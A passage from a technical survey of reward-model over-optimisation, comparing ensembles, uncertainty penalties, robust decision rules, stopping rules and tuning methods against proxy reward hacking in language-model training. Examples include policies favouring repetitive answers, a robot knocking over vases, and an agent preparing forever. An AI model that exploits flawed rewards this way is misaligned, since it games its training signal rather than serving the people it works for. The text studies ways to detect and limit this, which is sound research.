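On GSM8K, the penalty almost eliminated the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder sets, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response. The reward model was evidently misleading there, and caution helped mainly by reducing its influence. Reducing that influence is useful protection, but the results on the harder sets don't show that a trainer can get more out of a bad reward model by optimising it cautiously.

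Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the response the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the answer format the prompt required. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another question, the penalty moved a correct, properly formatted response from 976th place to first. A familiar format is correlated with correct answers in this task, but not necessarily in others.

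Accuracy depends on which features the predictor learns to reproduce. Predicting the output of a randomly initialised network, the standard curiosity method, raised GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 to at most 74.9%. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, probably because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

Yu and colleagues prove a benefit in a simplified case where features are normally distributed and the reward model adds irrelevant features to an otherwise correct reward. The advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log n). But best-of-n also improves with n in this case, only more slowly, so the theorem covers the mild selection effect and not an actual decline in quality.

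A penalty for unfamiliar features can also be a worst-case rule. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) treats the reward as a weighted sum of features h, with uncertain weights. If the errors in the weights have only a limited effect on ordinary responses (a mean square of at most B), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the largest amount by which they can lower a response's reward:

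√B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

where Σ is the covariance of the features on ordinary responses. With a single feature that usually differs from its average by about 0.1, a response that differs by 1 loses 10·√B. This covers errors of any direction in the weights, including ones that every member of an ensemble would share. It misses errors that appear in responses with ordinary-looking features.

### Larger and more recent tests

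Reinforcement learning on language models now often compares several responses to the same prompt, and standardises each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. One inflated score can distort the standardised rewards of the whole group. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good, short response scores 8 and a long, repetitive one scores 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. The good response's standardised reward is then −0.15 and the repetitive one's is 1.66, so training discourages the good response.

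Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response, and training gives less weight to responses with wide ranges. This avoids the extra computation of an ensemble. They report less reward hacking on three preference datasets. They adjust the ranges on held-out data so that, say, 90% of them contain the observed reward. But this coverage is guaranteed only if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out data, and optimisation changes the distribution. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, concludes that the effects of architecture and training settings on the quality of those estimates are worth testing separately.

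Large percentage improvements can come from very small tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in grid worlds, with further tests on simulated robot control. The language-model experiments are larger, but they differ in how they measure quality and how hard they optimise:

| Study | Judge of quality | Policy size | Strongest optimisation | Did quality fall without caution? |
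|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Gold model, 7 billion | 1.4 billion | Best-of-12,500; 10,000 training steps | Yes |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Larger reward model; prompted PaLM 2 | 770 million for summaries | Best-of-64; training until roughly converged | Only in reinforcement learning |
| *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* | Gold model, 6.7 billion | 1.3 billion | 15 epochs of training | Yes |
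| Huang and colleagues | Correct answers | 2 to 7 billion | Best-of-8,192 | Yes, with a weak reward model |
| Yu and colleagues | Correct answers | 3 billion | Best-of-512 | Yes |

An experiment can test whether a cautious rule prevents a decline in response quality only if quality declines with the ordinary method under the same conditions. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, best-of-64 was too weak to cause a decline, so the results show only that ensembles choose better responses. Coste and colleagues also found over-optimisation hard to produce in best-of-n with clean labels, so the absence of a decline there is weak evidence that cautious rules prevent one.

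None of the five studies relied on people to judge the final responses. Checking answers avoids the errors of a gold model, but limits the test to questions with known answers. A judge that learned from the same preferences as the proxies can score responses too highly. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2, which hadn't seen those preferences, than when they used their larger reward model. The policies are also far smaller than today's leading models, so it is unclear how well ensembles or penalties would work against a much more capable optimiser.

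### Fitting one reward function too early

All these methods fit the reward models, or the penalty, before seeing the candidate responses to a new prompt. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows that this order can lose information. In the paper's setting, every response is either good or bad, and the true reward function belongs to a known class. The trainer sees labelled responses to some prompts, then must pick a good response to another prompt from several candidates.

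In a version of one of their examples, each prompt has 101 possible responses, numbered 1 to 101. Responses up to some cut-off are good and the rest are bad, but the cut-off varies unpredictably between prompts. The reference policy gives the last good response half the time and the first bad one the other half. If the trainer draws enough candidates to see both, picking the good one is easy, because it is always the lower-numbered one.

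Suppose the trainer first fits a single good-or-bad reward function and then maximises it. That function's cut-off for a new prompt is a guess. Unless the guess is exactly right, both candidates get the same score and the trainer chooses at random. If the true cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100, the trainer picks a good response only 50.5% of the time, however many other prompts the training data cover.

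The uncertainty set contained enough information to choose well, because a lower number is never worse under any of its reward functions. Reducing the set to one function lost this information. Averaging over the set would have kept it, since the share of reward functions that accept a response falls as its number rises. The failure therefore depends on requiring the fitted reward function to rate each response as either good or bad. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether fitting a reward function with a full range of values would be enough in general.

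Keeping the whole set of reward functions and being pessimistic works in this example. The trainer knows that at least one candidate is good, removes the reward functions that reject them all, and picks the candidate that every remaining function accepts. But Hanneke and colleagues give a case where this fails. Response A is good on every prompt except possibly one, and response B is good on that one. The trainer doesn't know which prompt it is. For a new prompt, some of the remaining reward functions accept only A and others accept only B, so both responses have a minimum reward of 0 and pessimism doesn't distinguish between them. Always choosing A would be wrong on at most one prompt. Minimax regret doesn't distinguish between them either, because each choice has a regret of 1 under some reward function.

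Their own method learns to compare responses instead. It uses the training data to predict which of two responses is good when the other is bad, then compares every pair of new candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If these predictions are correct, the winner must be good, because each good candidate beats all the bad ones. A bad candidate can beat only other bad ones, so it has fewer wins than any good candidate.

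This method works with a finite amount of data exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. This is the largest number of response pairs for which every possible combination of winners matches some reward function in the class. The number of candidates needed depends on how often the reference policy gives a good response. If it does so at least 10% of the time, 53 candidates include a good one with a probability of more than 99%.

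The theorem requires the labels to be correct and the true reward function to be in the class. The new candidates must also come from the same reference policy as the training responses, so the guarantee doesn't cover a policy that reinforcement learning has already changed.

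## Choosing how cautious to be without seeing the true reward

Every cautious rule has a setting that controls how cautious it is, such as the radius of the uncertainty set, the correlation r that the trainer assumes between the proxy and the true reward, the weight on an ensemble's variance, or a limit on divergence from the reference policy. The guarantees hold for a given setting, but the trainer has to choose it.

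### Too little caution and too much

The earlier example with careful, passable and flashy responses illustrates both mistakes. The reward model overrates the flashy response, which the reference policy gives only 2% of the time. Suppose the trainer picks the policy with the highest value of

gain in score − ε·√χ²,

where ε is the assumed standard deviation of the reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses. The choice then depends on ε:

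| Assumed error ε | Policy chosen | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Always flashy | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 83% careful, 17% flashy | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 92% careful, 8% flashy | 0.86 |
| 0.09 | 94% careful, 6% flashy | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | The reference policy | 0.74 |

With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty has almost no effect. With 0.10, the trainer gains nothing by moving away from the reference policy, because the scores have a standard deviation of 0.093 on that policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the mean score by more than 0.093·√χ², so the penalty always outweighs the gain.

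The actual errors in this example have a standard deviation of 0.096. A trainer who knew this figure and used it would keep the reference policy and miss an improvement of 0.13, because with errors that large, every change of policy is harmful under some reward function in the uncertainty set, even if it is an improvement under the true one. The guarantee doesn't strictly hold at the best settings in the table.

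Too much caution also hurts performance with real language models. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ordinary training of a half-billion-parameter policy raised the gold score by 1.27 at its peak, compared with 0.79 for maximin over an uncertainty set around the same proxy. Two ensemble rules, the mean and the variance penalty, reached 0.94 and 1.00. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have beaten all three protections, but finding that peak requires the gold score.

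### Settings chosen with the true reward

Most published results, including those of Laidlaw and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, rely on settings chosen with the true reward or the correct answers, which a real trainer wouldn't have. The Wasserstein paper's own method aims for a small worst-case regret over an uncertainty set of radius δ around the proxy. The researchers use their gold model to choose the method's settings, though never to train the policy. They propose an initial estimate of δ from the gap between proxy and gold scores on a small set of pilot prompts, and recommend then tuning the other settings on held-out prompts scored by the gold model.

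Liu and colleagues are an exception, since they chose r by the worst-case value of the trained policy. A trainer can use that value to find the policy with the best guarantee if the assumed correlation is right, but not to check whether it is right.

Learned rewards seem to need this tuning more than checkable ones do. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies a method that discourages large gradients during training, as an alternative to the KL penalty. The researchers had to tune the strength of both methods in the experiments with human-feedback-style rewards, but they used one untuned default strength for the new method in the reasoning experiments.

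### How much optimisation the data can support

One could instead use the amount of feedback to set the limit on divergence. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but didn't find a clean law for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a law from a simple model.

In their model, there is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p, independently of the others. The trainer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. The reference policy picks a suitable response without knowing the rewards, and the new policy may move at most K nats of KL divergence away from it. The expected gain in true reward is then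 at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

σ measures how much there is to gain from choosing well. If all responses were equally good, σ would be 0 and feedback would not help. The fraction p measures how far the feedback carries over from one prompt to another. If p is tiny, few of the compared responses are useful for a new prompt.

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. The limit from K uses the inequality behind the KL penalty, applied to t times the reward's excess over its mean, for any positive t. Under the reference policy, the average of this quantity's exponential is at most e^(t²σ²/2), so

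gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K). This matches Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold score at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence.

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Of the compared responses, on average at most 2pM are suitable for a new prompt. Even a policy that always found the best of these would gain only σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

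For example, let σ = 1 and p = 1%. The table shows the KL budget at which the two limits meet, and roughly the n at which best-of-n uses that budget:

| Comparisons | Useful KL budget | Largest possible gain | Equivalent best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 545 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 54,000 |

With 100,000 comparisons, a budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2, and any budget above 7.6 nats allows at most 3.9. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats to the useful budget and 14% to the largest gain. For best-of-n, the useful n grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, but each tenfold increase in n adds less gain than the one before.

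The bound applies to every way of using the comparisons, so within this model it limits every decision rule, including maximin and minimax regret. Caution can still affect how close a policy gets to the bound, and whether the true reward falls when the policy moves further than the data support.

Such a fall comes from errors in the fitted proxy, as it did for the trainer whose prior left out large errors, and the bound alone doesn't predict it.

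Aouad and colleagues also show that a trainer can get fairly close to the upper limit. With about √(2M) responses, the trainer can compare every pair once and learn the full ranking. The gain then approaches σ·√(2·min{K, log(p·√(2M))}) as the data and the budget grow. Noisy Bradley–Terry choices eventually give the same result, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the noise averages out. If p stays fixed, the upper limit is eventually at most √2 times this gain. The gap is wider when p is small and data are limited, as in the example with 100,000 comparisons, where p·√(2M) is only about 4.5.

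To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons (300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts). They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold score on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the gain.

With noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak gain. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The results were similar when the team replaced best-of-n with the exponential formula for a KL penalty. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the line in √log M explained about 95% or 96% of the variation.

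These results clearly show that the gain grows much more slowly than the data. The exact formula is less certain, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy's results about equally well. The experiment also used the gold model to choose the best n in every case, so it doesn't show that a trainer could work out the right budget from M alone. That would require an estimate of p, a simplified summary of how well feedback generalises.

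The model also assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, whereas real reward models learn features that many responses share. The trainer in the model picks all the pairs in advance, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive questioning, like Regan and Boutilier's, to future work.

### A stopping rule from geometry

A trainer who can bound how far the proxy differs from the true reward can use the proxy score alone to decide when to stop training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the stopping rule from the geometry of the policies' visitation frequencies. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, because no frequency can be negative. Value is linear in the frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to an arrow pointing in the direction in which value rises fastest. Two reward functions rank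 all policies identically exactly when their arrows point the same way, ignoring any part of an arrow that adds the same value to every policy.

Suppose a policy has two adjustable frequencies, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and training starts with both at 0. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y, so the angle between their gradients is about 53 degrees. The steepest path up the proxy runs straight to x = 1, y = 0.5, where the proxy is 2.5 and the true reward is 1.5. Because x can't rise further, training can then raise the proxy only by raising y. At y = 1, the proxy has risen to 3, but the true reward has fallen to 1.

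Any angle below 90 degrees ensures that the true reward rises at first. Later, the path turns each time it meets another face of the solid, and each turn points it further from the proxy's arrow. The proxy therefore rises more slowly with distance, and the risk of reducing the true reward increases.

The stopping rule uses this slowdown. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop before the first step on which

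rise in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow.

When the proxy rises more slowly than this threshold, the step points more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's arrow, so it lowers at least one reward function within θ of the proxy. In the example, the proxy's arrow is √5 ≈ 2.24 long, and the proxy rises at a rate of 2.24 on the first part of the path and 1 on the second. With θ = 53°, the threshold is 1.79, so training stops at the turn, where the true reward is highest.

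In the same example, choosing the wrong θ lowers the true reward. If the trainer assumes 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.76 and training continues until the true reward has fallen to 1. If the trainer assumes 53 degrees but the proxy was exactly right, stopping at the turn gives a true reward of 2.5 instead of 3.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the proxy's rate of increase keeps falling along a path of policies, this stopping point has the best worst case of any policy on the path, over all reward functions of a given size within an angle θ of the proxy. This result is closely related to Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. Their correlation r is the cosine of a similar angle, so a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 66 degrees and 0.9 to about 26. But their bound compares the final policy with the reference policy, whereas the stopping rule applies at each step.

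The team tested the rule on small grid worlds, random decision processes and tree-shaped tasks, with 30,400 combinations of task, proxy and training method. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and in none with it.

The average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the type of task. It was highest in a grid world with a cliff and lowest in the random decision processes, where the median loss was about 0.1%. In some runs, stopping early increased the final true reward. Losses were smaller when the angle was small. These losses occurred even with the exact angle, which could be calculated because each proxy was a mix of the true reward and a random one.

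The trainer would have to estimate θ, either from the amount of data behind the reward model or by asking experts to judge behaviour directly. Overestimating θ only makes training stop too early, but underestimating it can remove the protection completely. The rule also needs distances between visitation frequencies. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating these from sampled behaviour, but warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The distances would be much harder to estimate for a language model, which has a vast number of possible responses.

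### Tuning the strength of selection

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tune the strength of selection directly, using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. They replace each proxy score with its rank u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n picks ranks with the density n·u^(n−1) given earlier, so they can calculate the average true reward for any n from how true reward varies with rank, without running best-of-n separately for each n.

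Suppose the true reward at rank u is u − 0.8·u^20. It rises with the proxy for most of the range and falls near the top. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) − 0.8·n/(n + 20).

This is 0.46 for n = 1, peaks at 0.67 for n = 5, and falls to 0.32 for n = 100. The HedgeTune algorithm finds the peak by looking for the n at which the slope is zero.

It can also tune a softer form of selection, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). At the best λ, true reward and proxy rank are uncorrelated among the selected responses. While that correlation is positive, raising λ helps. If the proxy is always misleading, the best λ is 0, which means picking at random.

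A third version of selection draws the number of extra candidates from a Poisson distribution and keeps the response with the highest score. For evenly spread scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. A trainer can therefore try different strengths of KL penalty by adjusting the average number of candidates, without training a new policy for each one.

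Khalaf and colleagues overgeneralise when they state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. For example, if the true reward at rank u is u − u^10 + u^100, the average under best-of-n rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls until n is about 26, then rises again towards 1. The claim holds when the true reward rises with rank up to some point and falls after it. Otherwise, a trainer should calculate the whole curve instead of stopping at the first peak.

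In one experiment with 60,000 responses to a single prompt, the team made the proxy misleading for its highest scores. Even when only the top 5% were misleading, the tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. In another experiment, they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on a gold model's labels and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Whenever best-of-n peaked and then declined, soft selection with a tuned λ reached the peak value and avoided the decline.

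This tuning also needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using scores from a language-model judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. But either is another proxy, and tuning can't correct errors that it shares with the everyday model.

### How much fresh judgement the setting needs

Setting the level of caution takes far fewer human judgements than training a reward model. If people compare responses from two settings on the same prompts, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate with a standard 5% test. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 800. A trainer who tries six settings and compares each with the next would need roughly 1,000 to 4,000 judgements. Many of the experiments used tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons to train the reward model.

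People should judge responses that the method selects. With n = 1,000, about 63% of the winners come from the top 0.1% of the reference policy's responses by score. If people judge 10,000 random responses from the reference policy, only about 10 will come from that group, so the estimate for n = 1,000 will be poor. Judging 500 winners instead is more informative and requires a twentieth as many judgements.

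When tasks have known answers, using a few of them during training can help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewards a policy based on an evaluator's answers to questions such as whether a solution is correct. In long training runs, this reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the fall in accuracy. The problems had whole-number answers, so the result may not carry over to tasks where people disagree about quality.

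A level of caution that works for one optimiser may fail for a stronger one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one response in 10,000 is bad but has an inflated score. In 500 trials, best-of-50 would return such a response two or three times, too rarely to affect the choice of caution level, but best-of-10,000 usually returns one. No reasonable number of judgements of best-of-50 outputs would show how serious the problem is for best-of-10,000.

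The angle in the stopping rule has the same weakness. It depends on which behaviours are possible, and a more capable system may have options that nobody considered when estimating the angle.

A fixed limit on divergence from the reference policy probably transfers better than a fixed penalty weight. With a fixed weight, an optimiser that finds higher scores at the same distance may move further from the reference policy, whereas a limit caps how far it can go. The limit may also carry over to a larger policy, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policy sizes that Gao and colleagues tested. But it wouldn't carry over from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, which uses far more divergence for the same improvement.

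Caution can also increase automatically as the policy moves. In the Wasserstein paper's method, for example, the radius δ of the uncertainty set grows with the KL divergence. The trainer still has to choose how fast δ grows, and the researchers used the gold model to help choose that rate.

The alternative is to keep checking the policy during training. *EvalStop* (2026) stops training after several consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and goes back to the best saved version of the policy. It wrongly stopped about 1.5% of healthy runs, but the training curves were simulated, with declines modelled on the results of Gao and colleagues. If people provide the evaluation, a trainer needs a few hundred new judgements at each check for as long as optimisation continues.

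## When the true reward lies outside the set considered

The argument that robust rules protect against over-optimisation has four premises:

1. The true reward function is in the uncertainty set.
2. The set remains informative about the behaviour that the optimiser reaches.
3. The trainer solves the robust problem itself, not a cheaper substitute.
4. The loss that the rule still allows is small enough to accept.

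If the true reward function is in the set, a policy's true regret is at most its largest regret across the set, and its true improvement over the reference is at least its smallest improvement across the set.

A true reward that lies only slightly outside the set adds little regret. If the true reward is R + e, where R is in the set, the policy's true regret is at most its regret under R plus the amount by which e favours the truly best policy over the chosen one. If e stays between -0.1 and 0.1 on every response, this adds at most 0.2. The guarantee fails when e can be large for some policies the optimiser might choose.

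### Attributes that the reward leaves out

One way to miss the true reward is to leave out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes that compete for shared resources. Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, and each unit added to one takes a unit from the other. Both have diminishing returns, with a utility of −(2^−a + 2^−b). The proxy mentions only a, so the agent keeps raising it:

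| a | b | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | −8.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.1 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

Optimisation helps while a is scarce, then does more and more harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for every proxy that omits an attribute, whatever the optimisation method, under these conditions:

- Utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Every attribute uses some of the shared resources.
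- For any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The loss is therefore unlimited only if the omitted attribute can fall without limit. The third condition also matters, because if utility were *a* + *b*, swapping one for the other would leave utility unchanged, and the agent could raise *a* forever without doing harm. *Against Proxy* disputes this condition and argues that two other conditions better describe how proxies fail.

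A proxy reward can also fail when it includes every attribute people value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider proxies that include all these attributes but trade them off at different rates than people do. If the possible outcomes are bounded, optimising such a proxy leads to an outcome where no attribute can rise without another falling. For at least one of these proxies, it is the worst outcome of that kind. In their example, an agent running a restaurant is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

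In the restaurant example, being cautious about the weights helps. Suppose the possible combinations of meals m and satisfaction s satisfy m² + s² ≤ 100, and the weight on meals could be anything from 0 to 1. Serving as many meals as possible gives m = 10 and s = 0, with a regret of 10 if only satisfaction matters. Maximin and minimax regret both give about 7.1 of each, which limits the regret to about 2.9.

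A robust decision rule doesn't help when every reward function in the set omits the same attribute. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is a weighted sum of speed and tidiness, and its balanced policy scores 6 on both. A new policy scores 6.1 on both by knocking over any vases in its way. The new policy scores higher for every weight, so expected value, maximin, minimax regret and Bewley's rule all prefer it. Widening the range of weights changes nothing, because every reward function in the set ignores vases. Limiting how far the robot's policy can move from a reference policy offers some protection if the reference policy rarely breaks vases.

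Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a true gain, but the agent has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the example with a and b, people would tell the agent to raise a while there is less of it than b, and to stop when the two are equal.

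Extreme caution makes the second remedy useless. An agent could destroy a vast amount of one attribute to gain a tiny amount of another, so the maximin choice over everything it might do is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for those in the proxy. A proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources then guarantees an improvement, as long as the changes are small. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state, but people have to know which attributes matter most at each point, and the agent has to work slowly enough for them to respond.

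*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests a way to look for omissions. The trainer describes the intended behaviour with a family of proxies, each with its own loss function, data and acceptable loss, then trains on some and tests on the rest. For an uncertainty set, this could mean withholding one kind of feedback, such as safety ratings, and checking whether the cautious policy still does well on it. A failure would reveal an omission, but the test can cover only the kinds of feedback that somebody thought to collect.

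### Feedback that the trainer misinterprets

The set can also exclude the true reward because the trainer has the wrong model of the reward or of the people giving feedback. More data can then make the trainer less cautious without making the set more accurate.

Suppose the true reward of an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x², which peaks at 200 words. The reference policy's answers are evenly spread between 0 and 100 words, and the trainer considers only rewards that are linear in length. The best-fitting line has a slope of 3. As the data grow, the uncertainty set shrinks to that line, and every rule based on the set favours longer answers, even though the true reward at 600 words is −12. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that, with a misspecified reward model, RLHF may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited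 data and training. Fresh feedback on the new policy's answers would help here, because a line fitted to answers of 300 to 400 words would have a slope of −3 and so favour shorter answers.

Fresh feedback doesn't help if the trainer misreads what people mean by it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a family of small tasks. One of them, with simple numbers, has three situations: waiting (reward 0), preparing (reward −1) and a payoff (reward 10). An attempt to move from waiting to preparing succeeds 10% of the time. Moving on from preparing leads to the payoff, which leads back to waiting. The best policy always moves on and averages a reward of 0.75 per step.

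People prefer preparing to waiting because its prospects are better. If the reward model is fitted as if this preference were a judgement about reward, it learns scores of 0 for waiting, 7.5 for preparing and 9.25 for the payoff. An agent that keeps preparing scores 7.5 per step, while one that moves on averages 1.4, so the agent prepares forever, at a true reward of −1 per step. The comparisons already cover all three situations, so better coverage would not correct the error.

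If the trainer added the correct interpretation to the uncertainty set, maximin would choose to move on, which is worth at least 0.75 under both interpretations. Minimax regret would still choose endless preparation, because moving on has a regret of 6.1 under the wrong interpretation, while preparing has a regret of 1.75 under the right one. Even when the set contains the true reward, a mistaken reward function with a larger scale can determine the choice.

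### Low average error and high regret

Even if the true reward is in the set, the set may provide little information about the responses that optimisation finds. Trainers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data, but *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) warns in its subtitle that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

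A reward model with a low average error can still lead to a policy with high regret. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a model might be exactly right except on one harmful response, which is worth 0 but scores 1. If this response makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data, the average error is only 0.0001. If the best alternative is worth 0.9, a policy that maximises the score always gives the harmful response and has a regret of 0.9.

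For any given data distribution that includes every response, a small enough average error does guarantee low regret. If the rarest response has probability p in the data and the average error is ε, the errors on any two responses add up to at most ε/p, and so the regret from maximising the score is also at most ε/p. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 words, so p is at most about 10^−470, and no realistic test could show that the average error is small enough.

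A KL penalty may not help. Suppose every other response is worth 0.5, and β is 0.05. The penalty's exponential formula multiplies the odds of the harmful response by e^10, or about 22,000, so the policy gives it 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is only 148, and the policy gives it 1.5% of the time. A strong enough penalty protects the policy, but a low average error doesn't show that the penalty is strong enough. At β = 0.05, the policy could still give a harmful response half the time with an average error of 0.000045.

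A cautious trainer could include every reward function that differs from the fitted one by at most 0.0001 on average over the reference policy's responses. This set contains the function under which the harmful response is worth 0, so maximin does not choose a policy that always gives that response. But the set also allows a full point of error on any other equally rare response, so the trainer avoids the error only by giving up on rare responses in general.

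Common responses can provide information about rare ones if they share features, and the coverage guarantees for pessimistic methods rely on this. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such analyses take the features as fixed, whereas neural reward models learn them from the data. A model trained on the reference policy's responses may not learn the features it needs after optimisation. An ensemble often can't reveal this problem, because its members tend to share the same errors.

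### Heavy-tailed errors

Heavy-tailed errors can make even a tiny KL divergence unsafe. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one above t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−kt) for every positive k. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

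Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The new policy raises this chance to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy:

| t | Chance under the reference | Chance under the new policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
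| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 |

The policy in the last row almost always responds as before, so its true reward has hardly changed. The rise comes from very rare responses with enormous errors. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 12 nats.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true worth, the outlook is much better. Kwa and colleagues prove that when true worth has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty then raises it without limit. Both conditions matter. Suppose true worth follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes no errors on responses worth more than 1 or less than −1, but its errors on the rest have a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large errors. However strict the selection,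 average worth approaches only 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better ordinary responses need smaller errors to reach a high score, so selection favours them.)

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

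Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for sequences with especially high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

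Given these measurements, heavy tails do not seem to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think it probably occurred because errors and true worth are not independent, though OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. They don't claim that training would necessarily find the policies in their theorem. But they think that with a fixed limit on KL divergence, true reward would probably end up near its starting level. Once a policy occasionally gives an overrated response, switching to a more overrated one raises the score with little extra divergence, while improving ordinary answers uses up the allowed divergence.

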